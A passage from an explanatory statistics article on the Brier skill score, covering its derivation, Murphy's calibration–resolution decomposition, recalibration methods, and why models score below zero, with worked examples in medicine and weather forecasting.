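# The Brier skill score: judging probabilistic predictions against the event rate, and what a negative score means

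## What does the Brier skill score measure?

The Brier skill score (BSS) measures the accuracy of probability predictions for events that either happen or do not, such as rain tomorrow, a relapse within a year, or a default on a loan. It compares the squared error of the predictions with that of a simpler forecast, which usually predicts the event's overall frequency for every case. Perfect predictions score 1, predictions no more accurate than the simpler forecast score 0, and less accurate ones score below 0. The score comes from weather forecasting, and statisticians in medicine and machine learning now use it under several other names.

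A single probabilistic prediction is almost never right or wrong. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, whether it rains that day does not show whether the forecast was good. A set of predictions, however, can be graded. Let n be the number of cases in the set. For each case, p is the predicted probability of the event and y is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The event rate, b, is the share of the n cases in which the event happened, which is also the average of the y's.

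### Brier's score and honest forecasts

The underlying measure of error dates from 1950 and the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, started from an old quarrel among meteorologists. A forecaster who knew the grading scheme could play it, and announce something other than what he expected to happen. Brier wanted a scheme that gave him no reason to, and for probability forecasts he found one. In its modern form the Brier score (BS) is the mean squared gap between prediction and outcome:

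BS = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Brier's original version added the squared errors for every class, both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the modern score for a yes/no event. His worked example used ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. All the figures below use the modern scale.

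Why does squaring the error remove the temptation to hedge? Suppose the forecaster believes that the event has probability q, and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the cost is (1 − p)²; otherwise the cost is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the term (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and raises the expected score otherwise. The Brier score is therefore proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines proper scores for forecasts of any kind, and calls a score "strictly proper" if, as with the Brier score, every other report has a worse expected score.

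Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, notes that the mean absolute error, which averages the gaps between forecast and outcome without squaring them, is not strictly proper. If a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of rain, reporting 0.3 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while reporting 0 gives only 0.30. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting 0. Under the Brier score, where lower is also better, the expected scores are 0.21 for the honest report and 0.30 for a report of 0.

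### Predicting the event rate every time

The 0.21 in that example is q(1 − q), the part of the expected score that no choice of p can remove. The same expression gives the best expected score for a forecaster who cannot tell one case from another.

Such a forecaster gives every case the same probability, say c. In a share b of the cases the event happens and the cost is (1 − c)². In the remaining share, 1 − b, the cost is c². The average is

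b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c² = (c − b)² + b(1 − b)

The constant prediction with the lowest Brier score is the event rate, b, and its score is b(1 − b). This follows from the earlier algebra with b in place of q. Brier stated the result for any number of classes. In his ten cases b was 0.3, so predicting a probability of rain of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, and predicting 0 every time would have scored 0.30.

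Brier also recognized that nobody knows b in advance. A forecaster would have to estimate it from past records, and if those records had suggested 0.2, the constant forecast would have scored 0.22. The extra 0.01 is (0.2 − 0.3)². Either constant can serve as the reference forecast, the simple prediction against which we compare a model. In this report, the reference is the event rate of the cases under study unless the text names another. The choice of reference can change the skill score, sometimes by a lot.

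### From the Brier score to the skill score

Meteorologists have a general recipe for turning a measure of accuracy into a measure of skill, and the glossary of the American Meteorological Society derives the BSS from it. Take the improvement over the reference forecast and divide it by the improvement that a perfect forecast would achieve. A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, so the recipe shortens to

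BSS = 1 − BS / (BS of the reference forecast)

and, when the reference is the event rate, to

BSS = 1 − BS / (b(1 − b))

Brier's ten forecasts have a BSS of 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55, which means their mean squared error was about 55% lower than that of the best constant forecast. Other positive scores are read the same way. A BSS of 0.25 means that the mean squared error is a quarter lower than the reference's, not that a quarter of the predictions were right.

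A BSS of 1 requires a prediction of exactly 1 whenever the event happens and 0 whenever it doesn't, which is much harder than getting the probabilities right. Suppose the true risks in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model predicts each person's risk correctly. No model could do better, but its Brier score would still be about 0.167, as Hoessly's simulations confirm. Predicting the event rate of 0.5 for everyone would score 0.25, so the model's BSS would be only about 0.33.

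A score of 0 means the predictions have the same squared error as the reference. Predicting b every time gives this score, but a model that distinguishes between cases can also score 0 if its other errors cancel the gain from doing so.

Below 0 the squared error is larger than the reference's. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, draws the blunt conclusion that one might as well use the standard forecast instead. How far down can the score go? The worst possible Brier score is 1, for being certain and wrong every time, so for a given event rate the floor is 1 − 1/(b(1 − b)). That is −3 when b is 50%, about −10 when b is 10% and about −100 when b is 1%. Since b can be as close to 0 as one likes, the range runs from minus infinity to 1. (If the event always happens, or never does, then b(1 − b) is 0 and the BSS has no value at all.)

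Whether the BSS is proper depends on how the reference score is set, and sources classify it differently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) classes it as strictly proper. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by the JWGFVR, a working group of meteorologists, lists it as not strictly proper. If the reference score is a number fixed beforehand, the BSS is a linear function of the BS, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If b is calculated from the outcomes being predicted, the denominator varies with those outcomes, and forecasters can in theory improve their expected score slightly by reporting probabilities that differ from what they believe. This gain shrinks as n grows. Models tested on the same outcomes share the same denominator, so the BSS ranks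 them in the same order as the BS.

### Why the raw score misleads

If the order is the same, the division may look like a needless step. It matters as soon as someone reads a Brier score alone, or compares scores from two populations. Consider a model with a Brier score of 0.08:

| Event rate b | BS of the constant, b(1 − b) | BS of the model | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
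| 10% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

At an event rate of 50%, a model with a Brier score of 0.08 removes about two thirds of the squared error that would result from always predicting the event rate. At 10%, it removes a ninth. At 5%, always predicting the event rate would score 0.0475, so the model would be worse than no model.

Predicting "never" every time requires no model, yet for an event that happens in 1% of cases it gets a Brier score of 0.01, which looks very good on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. Always predicting a probability of 1% scores slightly better, at 0.0099, so the BSS of "never" is about −0.01. According to JWGFVR, the rarer the event, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any real skill.

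In Hoessly's simulations, inaccurate predictions of one condition got a better raw Brier score than exact predictions of another. The simulations use realistic patient risks, taken from models of smoking (26.3% of people smoked) and osteoporosis (7% had it) in a US health survey. Predictions equal to each person's exact risk of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. Osteoporosis predictions that Hoessly had deliberately raised by 0.1 had a median of 0.064, and lower is better. Dividing each score by b(1 − b), which is roughly 0.19 for smoking and 0.065 for osteoporosis, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a BSS of about 0.13 for the exact predictions and 0.02 for the raised ones.

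The BSS removes the effect of the event rate on the constant prediction's score, but not differences in how predictable two events are. Exact predictions of osteoporosis, with a median Brier score of 0.054, have a BSS of about 0.17, compared with 0.13 for exact predictions of smoking, although neither set can be improved. *The index of prediction accuracy* (Kattan and Gerds, 2018) therefore warns against easy comparisons across studies or populations.

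### The same number as R²

Anyone who has fitted a regression has met this quantity before. The coefficient of determination, R², compares the squared errors of a regression with the squared distances of the outcomes from their own mean. With p as the fitted value,

R² = 1 − Σ (y − p)² / Σ (y − mean of y)²

If the outcomes are all 0 or 1, their mean is the event rate, b. Dividing the top sum by n gives the Brier score, and dividing the bottom sum by n gives b(1 − b). So the BSS is R² computed on 0/1 outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues identify it with the sums-of-squares version of R². The version needs to be specified because there are several other R²-like measures for yes/no outcomes, some based on likelihoods.

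The identity makes negative values look odd at first, because many textbooks introduce R² as a share of variance between 0 and 1. That range holds for a least-squares regression with an intercept, on the data used to fit it. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. It could set every slope to zero and the intercept to b, which would give the constant forecast. The fitted equation therefore can't have a larger squared error than the constant forecast, so R² can't fall below 0 there.

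This isn't guaranteed on new data, because the coefficients are now fixed and were the best choice for different cases. For example, a regression might have one yes/no predictor, a trait that half the people in the training data have. If the event happened to 75% of the people with the trait and 25% of those without it, the regression predicts 0.75 and 0.25. Its Brier score on the training data is 0.1875, against 0.25 for the constant, so its BSS is 0.25. If the pattern was a fluke and the event happens to half of each group in a new sample, every prediction is 0.25 away from the frequency in its group, which adds 0.0625 to the constant's 0.25. The regression's Brier score is then 0.3125 and its BSS is −0.25.

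The confusion also arises because people often compute R² as the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is never negative. For a least-squares fit on its own training data, this gives the same result as computing R² from the squared error. On new data the two results can be very different, because predictions that are all too high or too extreme change the squared error but not the correlation.

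### Names in different fields

The same few quantities have collected a surprising number of labels.

| | Meteorology | Medicine | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS | Brier score | Brier score | Brier score loss |
| BSS | Brier skill score | scaled Brier score; index of prediction accuracy (IPA) | D² Brier score |
| Event rate b | climatology | prevalence or incidence | class proportion |
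| Reference forecast | reference or standard forecast | null model | null model |

The name IPA comes from Kattan and Gerds. The machine-learning label comes from scikit-learn, a widely used software library, whose documentation for the function *d2_brier_score* describes the result as the fraction of the Brier score explained. Forecasters of political and economic events usually call b the base rate.

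The Brier skill score (BSS) is different from the "Brier Index" that Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The Brier Index is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage, and it doesn't use the event rate as a reference. Always giving a 0% chance to an event that happens 1% of the time gets a Brier Index of 90%, but a BSS just below zero.

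### Two neighbouring terms: AUC and calibration

Reports on prediction models usually give other measures alongside or instead of the BSS. The most common is the AUC, the chance that a random case with the event received a higher prediction than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases with a prediction of 0.2 turn out to have the event.

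The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, while the BSS also depends on their values. One can split the BSS exactly into a part for calibration and a part for how well the predictions separate cases with different event frequencies. An example from Van Calster and colleagues shows how much the two measures can differ. ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. If all its predictions were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91. But no woman would have a predicted risk above 1%, the Brier score would be about 0.48, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of 49%, and the BSS would be about −0.9.

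## How do calibration and resolution make up the score?

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published an exact way to split the Brier score into parts in 1973. One part measures calibration. Another, called resolution, measures how much the event's frequency varies between cases given different predictions.

### Murphy's three terms

Sort the cases into groups, so that every case in group k has the same predicted probability, p_k. Let n_k be the number of cases in the group and f_k the share of them in which the event happened. Murphy's result is

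BS = REL − RES + UNC

where

REL = Σ (n_k/n)(p_k − f_k)²

RES = Σ (n_k/n)(f_k − b)²

UNC = b(1 − b)

REL is the calibration error. Murphy called it "reliability", although it is large when the forecasts are unreliable. RES is the resolution, which is 0 if the event is equally common in every group. UNC is the uncertainty, the Brier score of predicting b every time, and it doesn't depend on the forecasts.

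Murphy's own proof was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a route that takes a few lines. Score three forecasts on the same cases: the predictions that the model issued, a recalibrated version that replaces each p_k with f_k, and the constant b. Then add and subtract:

BS(issued) = [BS(issued) − BS(recalibrated)] − [BS(constant) − BS(recalibrated)] + BS(constant)

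This is true of any three numbers, because everything on the right cancels except BS(issued). What needs proof is that the brackets equal Murphy's terms. Siegert expands the squares, but the algebra for constant forecasts already contains the answer. If a share f of a group has the event and every case in the group gets the prediction c, the group's mean squared error is (c − f)² + f(1 − f). In group k, then, the three forecasts score

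- issued: (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)
- recalibrated: f_k(1 − f_k)
- constant: (b − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k)

In group k, the issued forecast's score is higher than the recalibrated forecast's by (p_k − f_k)², and the constant forecast's score is higher than the recalibrated forecast's by (f_k − b)². Averaging these differences over the groups gives REL and RES, respectively.

The derivation also explains what the terms mean. REL is the amount of squared error that recalibration would remove. RES is the amount by which the recalibrated forecast beats the constant. Putting the decomposition into the definition of the skill score gives

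BSS = 1 − (REL − RES + UNC)/UNC = (RES − REL)/UNC

So the BSS is negative exactly when the calibration error is larger than the resolution. Perfect recalibration would raise the BSS to RES/UNC, which is never below 0.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score, not just squared error, splits in the same way. He also tied resolution to knowledge by showing that if forecaster A could statistically imitate forecaster B just by adding random noise to A's own forecasts, then A has at least as much resolution as B.

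### A thousand patients

Among 1,000 hypothetical patients, 200 have a 30% risk of relapse within a year and 800 have a 5% risk. For simplicity, the relapses match these risks exactly, with 60 in the high-risk group and 40 in the low-risk group. The event rate b is then 10%, and UNC is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

A model that predicts 0.30 for the high-risk patients and 0.05 for the others has no calibration error. Its resolution is

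RES = 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010

Its Brier score is therefore 0.09 − 0.010 = 0.08, and its BSS is 0.010/0.09, or about 0.11.

A model given only these two risks cannot score higher, because the difference between the groups accounts for only a ninth of the total squared error.

Now suppose the model exaggerates:

| Prediction for high-risk / low-risk patients | REL | RES | BS | BSS |
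|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 5% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.11 |
| 40% / 10% | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.084 | 0.07 |
| 50% / 10% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0 |

Predicting 40% and 10% is a fairly mild error, but it reduces the model's skill score by two fifths. At 50% and 10% the score falls to zero, even though the model separates the two groups as well as before. All three versions have the same AUC, 0.72 if ties count as half. Any further exaggeration makes the BSS negative, and training on artificially rebalanced data can push predictions for these patients far past that point.

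### What recalibration cannot recover

Recalibrating either of the exaggerated versions would restore the first row of the table but could not improve on it. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that for any proper score, recalibration can reduce only the calibration error and cannot add a distinction that the model failed to make. In their example, the event happens to 90% of one half of a population and 10% of the other half, and a model predicts 50% for everyone. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from treating the two halves alike. A model that distinguished them could reach a BSS of 0.64. This model's BSS is 0, and recalibration cannot raise it because there is no calibration error to remove.

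Murphy's RES does not depend on whether the higher predictions go to the higher-risk patients. Suppose a programming error swaps the labels, so that the high-risk patients get 5% and the low-risk patients 30%. The two groups still relapse at different rates, so RES is still 0.010, but REL rises to 0.0625 and the BSS drops to −0.58. The predictions contain the same information as before, but they would mislead anyone who took them at face value.

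### The reliability diagram

Meteorologists show these quantities in a reliability diagram, which plots each group of cases as a point, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. A forecaster who always predicts b produces a single point, where the diagonal crosses the horizontal line at height b. REL is the weighted mean squared vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, and RES is their weighted mean squared vertical distance from that horizontal line.

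The diagram can also show which groups raise the BSS and which lower it. Apart from its weight, a group with prediction p and frequency f adds this to RES − REL:

(f − b)² − (p − f)² = (p − b)(2f − p − b)

The product is zero on the vertical line p = b and on the line f = (p + b)/2, which has a slope of one half and lies midway between the diagonal and the horizontal line at b. Meteorologists call this second line the no-skill line. To the right of the vertical line, points above the no-skill line raise the BSS and points below it lower the BSS. To the left, the effect is reversed.

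A group raises the score if its prediction is on the same side of b as its actual frequency and less than twice as far from b. High-risk patients relapse 20 percentage points more often than average, so any prediction between 10% and 50% raises the score. Low-risk patients relapse 5 points less often than average, so their range is 0% to 10%. One version of the model predicts 50% for high-risk patients and 10% for low-risk patients. Both predictions are at the edge of their range, so that version scores exactly 0.

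Descriptions of this region are often slightly wrong. JWGFVR describes the points that help as those between the no-skill line and the diagonal, but points beyond the diagonal also help. For example, predicting 20% for the high-risk patients understates their risk by 10 points, and it contributes exactly as much to the BSS as predicting 40%, which overstates their risk by the same amount. *RelDiag* (Kröner, Rust and colleagues, 2015), the manual for a plotting tool, gives the region's other border as the horizontal line at b, but it should be the vertical line at b.

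If the points fall on a straight line of slope s through the point for the constant forecast, then f − b = s(p − b), and each group's contribution becomes (2s − 1)(p − b)². The BSS is therefore positive if s is above one half and negative if it is below.

Weisheimer and Palmer (2014), in *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, built a grading scheme around this slope. They examined a European forecasting centre's predictions that a coming season would fall in the warmest, coldest, wettest or driest third of past seasons, for 21 land regions. For each region and event, they fitted a line to the reliability diagram and resampled the data to estimate the slope's uncertainty. Forecasts of warm winters in the Sahel got the top grade of 5, which required a slope compatible with 1 and clearly inside the region of positive skill. Forecasts with a slope reliably above one half, but short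 of 1, got a 4. Forecasts of dry summers in northern Europe got a 1, labelled "dangerously useless".

Weisheimer and Palmer grade the slope rather than the BSS because a forecast system can be useful even when its BSS is small. They imagine a system that predicts the usual probability of one third in most years and departs from it only occasionally, but is right to do so. Its BSS would be small because most of its forecasts add nothing. They would still give it a 5, since a farmer could act on the rare forecasts that differ from the average.

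### Estimating the terms from data

Murphy's formula suits forecasters who choose from a short list of probabilities, such as 10%, 20% and 30%. A statistical model's predictions have many decimal places, so usually no two cases have the same prediction. Each case then forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The formula still holds, but it gives REL = BS and RES = UNC for any model, so even randomly generated predictions get perfect resolution.

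The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treat each bin as a group with its average prediction as p_k. The three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. In *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed that to restore the sum, one must add the variance of the predictions within the bins and subtract twice the covariance between predictions and outcomes within the bins.

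For example, if all 1,000 patients go in a single bin, the calibrated model's average prediction and the event rate are both 10%, so REL and RES are both 0 and the three-term sum is 0.09. The actual Brier score is 0.08. Within the bin, the variance of the predictions and their covariance with the outcomes are both 0.010. Adding the variance and subtracting twice the covariance gives the actual score: 0.09 + 0.010 − 0.020 = 0.08.

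Stephenson and colleagues decomposed the Brier score for 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more than the actual score. Stephenson and colleagues suggest counting the two extra terms as part of the resolution, which makes the resolution less sensitive to the number of bins.

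Siegert explains the leftover more simply, noting that replacing predictions with their bin averages creates a new forecast, and the three terms add up to that forecast's score rather than the original's. Siegert's fix is also simpler. It is to calculate REL as the Brier score of the forecast as issued minus the Brier score of the recalibrated forecast. The three terms then add up exactly to the original score, because REL includes the leftover.

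The split between REL and RES depends on the recalibration method, even when the terms add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert used 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the one before. Their Brier score was 0.139 and UNC was 0.241, so the BSS was about 0.42. Recalibrating with five bins gave a REL of 0.022 and a RES of 0.125, while a smooth curve from logistic regression gave 0.010 and 0.113. Switching from bins to the curve more than halved the apparent calibration error but did not change the skill score.

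### Noise that looks like miscalibration

More bins shrink the gap in the sum, but they bring in noise. Let t_k be the true event frequency in a bin. In a sample of n_k cases the observed frequency f_k strays from t_k by chance, with a variance of t_k(1 − t_k)/n_k. That variance adds to the expected squared gap between f_k and the prediction. Weighted and summed over the bins, it raises the expected REL by

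(1/n) Σ t_k(1 − t_k)

The sum has one term per bin, so the excess grows with the number of bins and shrinks with the number of cases. RES rises by the same amount minus b(1 − b)/n, which is subtracted because the event rate comes from the same noisy sample.

Suppose there are only 100 patients, 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk, and the calibrated model's predictions differ just enough within each group to spread the patients over 20 bins of five. The expected REL is about 0.016, even though the model has practically no calibration error. The expected RES is about 0.025, while the true figure is 0.010. The two errors nearly cancel in the BSS, but an analyst who reads the terms separately would conclude that the model is badly calibrated and that recalibration could lift its BSS to about 0.28, when the most it could reach is 0.11.

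*Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) finds that the terms of the empirical decomposition, when calculated from a sample, overstate what recalibration could achieve. Ferro and Fricker (2012) add that REL is too high on average and UNC too low, while RES can err in either direction. RES is too low when there are few bins and the event almost always or almost never happens in each, because the deduction for the noisy event rate is then the larger part of the bias. They propose a correction that reduces the bias and prove that no decomposition can remove it entirely.

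### Letting the data choose the bins

Small changes in the bins can also change the whole reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, give an example using rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in the summer of 2016. For one forecasting method, diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins looked as if they came from three different forecasters.

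Their alternative, CORP, leaves the analyst no choice to make. It assumes only that the event should not become less frequent as the predicted probability rises. Among all recalibrated forecasts that satisfy this condition, it takes the one with the lowest Brier score. Statisticians call this isotonic regression, and a simple procedure, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, finds the solution:

1. Sort the cases by predicted probability and give each its own bin, with a frequency of 0 or 1.
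2. Wherever a bin has a higher frequency than the next one up, merge the two and take their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall.

If six cases, sorted from lowest to highest prediction, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the second and third are out of order because the outcome falls from 1 to 0. Merging them gives a frequency of 1/2. That is still above the fourth outcome, 0, so the fourth case is merged too, which lowers the frequency to 1/3. The recalibrated predictions are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

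Siegert's differences then give the two terms, which Dimitriadis and colleagues call miscalibration and discrimination. Neither term can be negative, and the decomposition is exact. If the observed frequencies rise with the predictions, the terms equal Murphy's. They differ for the model with swapped labels, because isotonic regression would merge the model's two groups into one. The model's discrimination would then be 0, and the whole shortfall would count as miscalibration.

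For the forecasts at Niamey the method gives the following figures. The last column follows from the others.

| Forecast | BS | REL | RES | BSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model (ENS) | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | −0.09 |
| Past weather records (EPC) | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.04 |
| ENS with statistical correction (EMOS) | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Statistical model (Logistic) | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.16 |

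ENS, a leading weather model, did worse than predicting the event rate every day, even though its resolution was the second highest of the four. It scored poorly because its probabilities were exaggerated. When it put the chance of rain between about 17% and 38%, it rained on 12.5% of those days.

In theory, perfect recalibration would have given ENS a BSS of 0.044/0.244, or 0.18. This is surely too high, because the recalibration is fitted to the same 86 days on which it is scored. EMOS, an actual attempt to correct ENS, reached only 0.05. It removed most of the calibration error but also lost about a third of the resolution.

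CORP diagrams have bands around the diagonal that show how far a calibrated forecast would typically stray from it by chance in a sample of that size. The bands assume that the cases are independent, but consecutive days of weather may not be. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that CORP estimated the event frequencies more accurately than every binning rule they tried, at all sample sizes.

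### Later work on the decomposition

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the method from yes/no events to predictions of averages and quantiles. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) links the miscalibration term to a formal test of whether a model is calibrated.

Researchers disagree about how well isotonic regression resists noise. Dimitriadis and colleagues argued that it avoids following chance patterns because its estimated event frequencies can't fall as the forecast probability rises. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) consider it prone to overfitting and recalibrate with a straight line instead. A line has only two coefficients to estimate and lets them test whether two forecasters differ in calibration or in discrimination, but it misses any miscalibration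 that isn't linear. That seems a reasonable trade with few cases, while with many thousands noise affects isotonic regression much less.

Testing calibration and resolution separately can reveal differences that are not apparent from the total score. Professional forecasters of US inflation had better scores than ordinary consumers in a survey, but usually not significantly better. Dimitriadis and Puke separated calibration from resolution and found that the two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at telling high inflation from low.

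The decomposition has also exposed a bad habit in machine learning, where many researchers report calibration error alone. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, went back to a study that had recommended a form of binning as a way to recalibrate image classifiers. Resin applied it to seven models that sort pictures into 100 categories, treating each category as a yes/no event with an event rate of 1%. These are the averages, with REL, RES and BS multiplied by 100 and the BSS calculated from them:

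| Predictions | REL | RES | BS | BSS | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.039 | 0.702 | 0.327 | 0.67 | 77.5% |
| After binning | 0.003 | 0.128 | 0.865 | 0.13 | 48.3% |
| After smoothed isotonic regression | 0.033 | 0.703 | 0.320 | 0.68 | 77.3% |

Binning removed over 90% of the calibration error, the only thing the original study measured. It also removed most of the resolution, because it gives every prediction in a bin the same new value. Smoothed isotonic regression, which draws sloping lines between the steps, removed much less calibration error but gave a better forecast than binning.

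All these methods assume that the cases are of one kind, so that "the event" means the same thing throughout. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that this fails in contests that mix questions about elections, epidemics and share prices, where the wording of each question determines which answer counts as the event. Wording can change the skill score even for the 1,000 patients. If we ask of each patient in a random half whether they will relapse, and of each of the others whether they will stay well, the calibrated model's Brier score is still 0.08. But the event rate is now about 50%, UNC is 0.25, and the BSS rises from 0.11 to 0.68, although the forecasts contain no new information. To address this, Merkle and Hartman average the terms over many random choices of which answer counts as the event.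 The same problem affects decompositions of language models' forecasts on mixed questions.

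## How does a model come to score below zero?

A model has a negative BSS when its calibration error (REL) is larger than its resolution (RES). Unless this is due to chance in a small sample, the model's miscalibration adds more to its Brier score than its ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones subtracts.

Small errors in the predicted risks are often enough to bring the score below zero. Among the 1,000 patients of the previous section, 200 have a 30% risk of relapse and 800 have a 5% risk, and RES is 0.010. The square root of 0.010 is 0.1, so a model scores below zero if its predictions are typically off by more than 10 percentage points. The limit is lower for rarer events. If b is 1% and a perfectly calibrated model would have the same BSS of 0.11, the limit is about 3 points.

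### The wrong overall level

A model can be right about who is at higher risk and wrong about how common the event is. The plainest case is a forecaster who gives every case the same probability, c. That forecast's Brier score is (c − b)² + b(1 − b), so

BSS = −(c − b)² / [b(1 − b)]

Predicting 10% for an event that happens 1% of the time gives a skill score of −0.0081/0.0099, or −0.82. The opposite mistake, predicting 1% for an event that happens 10% of the time, gives only −0.09. The error is 9 percentage points in both cases, but the score divides the squared error by a much smaller number when the event is rarer.

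If a calibrated model's predictions all shift by the same amount d, the BSS falls by d²/[b(1 − b)]. Raising every patient's predicted risk of relapse by 10 percentage points, to 40% or 15%, lowers the BSS from 0.11 to exactly 0. Raising it by 15 points instead lowers the BSS to −0.14. The AUC stays at 0.72 because the order of the patients doesn't change.

Dimitriadis and Puke split miscalibration into an unconditional part, which comes from the average prediction being too high or too low, and a conditional part, which is the rest. Neither part can be negative, so the conditional part can't cancel the error from the average prediction.

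A model's predictions are often at the wrong level because the model is used under different conditions from those it was fitted in. A hospital may adopt a model fitted to sicker patients elsewhere, or treatment may improve so that the old risks no longer apply. Suppose a new drug halves every patient's risk of relapse, to 15% and 2.5%, while the model still predicts 30% and 5%. The event rate is now 5%, REL is 0.005 and RES is 0.0025, so the BSS is −0.05. If the drug cuts the risks to a fifth of their original values, the BSS is −0.63. The AUC is still 0.70, so someone who monitored only the AUC would have little reason to suspect a problem.

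### Overconfidence

A model can also get the average right and claim too much about individual cases. In 1988 Murphy published a formula that separates this fault from a wrong level. The documentation of climpred, a software library for checking climate forecasts, gives it for squared-error skill scores in general. Let r be the correlation between predictions and outcomes, s_p and s_y their standard deviations, and m the average prediction. Then

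BSS = r² − (r − s_p/s_y)² − ((m − b)/s_y)²

For 0/1 outcomes, s_y is the square root of b(1 − b), so the last term is the constant forecaster's penalty with m in place of c. The middle term penalizes predictions that vary too much or too little. The remaining term, r², is the best score that stretching, shrinking or shifting the predictions could achieve.

For an unbiased forecast, m equals b and the last term disappears. Writing v for the relative spread, s_p/s_y, leaves

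BSS = r² − (r − v)² = v(2r − v)

This is negative when v exceeds 2r, that is, when the predictions' spread, relative to that of the outcomes, is more than twice their correlation with the outcomes. It is highest when v equals r. On the reliability diagram, the least-squares line through the cases has a slope of r/v, so v exceeds 2r exactly when the slope is below one half.

Suppose that half the cases have a 60% chance of the event and the other half have a 40% chance. The event rate is 50%, s_y is 0.5, and the correlation is 0.2 for every row of this table:

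| Prediction for the two halves | Relative spread v | BSS |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.8 | −0.32 |

A forecaster who knows this little has to keep forecasts close to the event rate. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) notes that the best forecast by squared error varies less than the observations unless the correlation is perfect, contrary to the instinct that good forecasts should vary as much as the thing they forecast. With v equal to 1 the formula gives 2r − 1, so an unbiased forecast that varies as much as the outcomes scores above zero only if its correlation with them is above one half. For the relapse patients, the calibrated model's correlation is one third.

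A negative score usually comes from overfitting. The regression in the first section, for example, had fitted a chance pattern, so its predictions for new cases were too extreme. Medical statisticians check for this with the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the predictions, log(p/(1 − p)). A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, though not necessarily by enough to make the BSS negative. Pulling the predictions towards the average corrects this. In the last row of the table, dividing each prediction's distance from 50% by four restores 60% and 40%.

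### Training on rebalanced data

Besides overfitting by accident, modellers distort probabilities on purpose. If an event happens in 1% of cases, a good model may never predict a probability above 50%, so a 50% cutoff would classify every case as "no". Modellers often respond by making the event more frequent in the training data, usually until events and non-events are equal in number. *Undersampling* discards non-events at random, *oversampling* copies events at random, and *SMOTE* (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new events by interpolating between real ones.

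Undersampling the 1,000 patients keeps all 100 who relapsed and 100 of the 900 who did not. The high-risk group now has 60 relapses and about 16 non-relapses instead of 140, so a model that learns the new data perfectly predicts a 79% chance of relapse. The low-risk group has 40 relapses and about 84 non-relapses instead of 760, so the model predicts 32%. The odds of relapse rise ninefold in both groups. In general, full balancing multiplies the odds by (1 − b)/b, where b is the original event rate.

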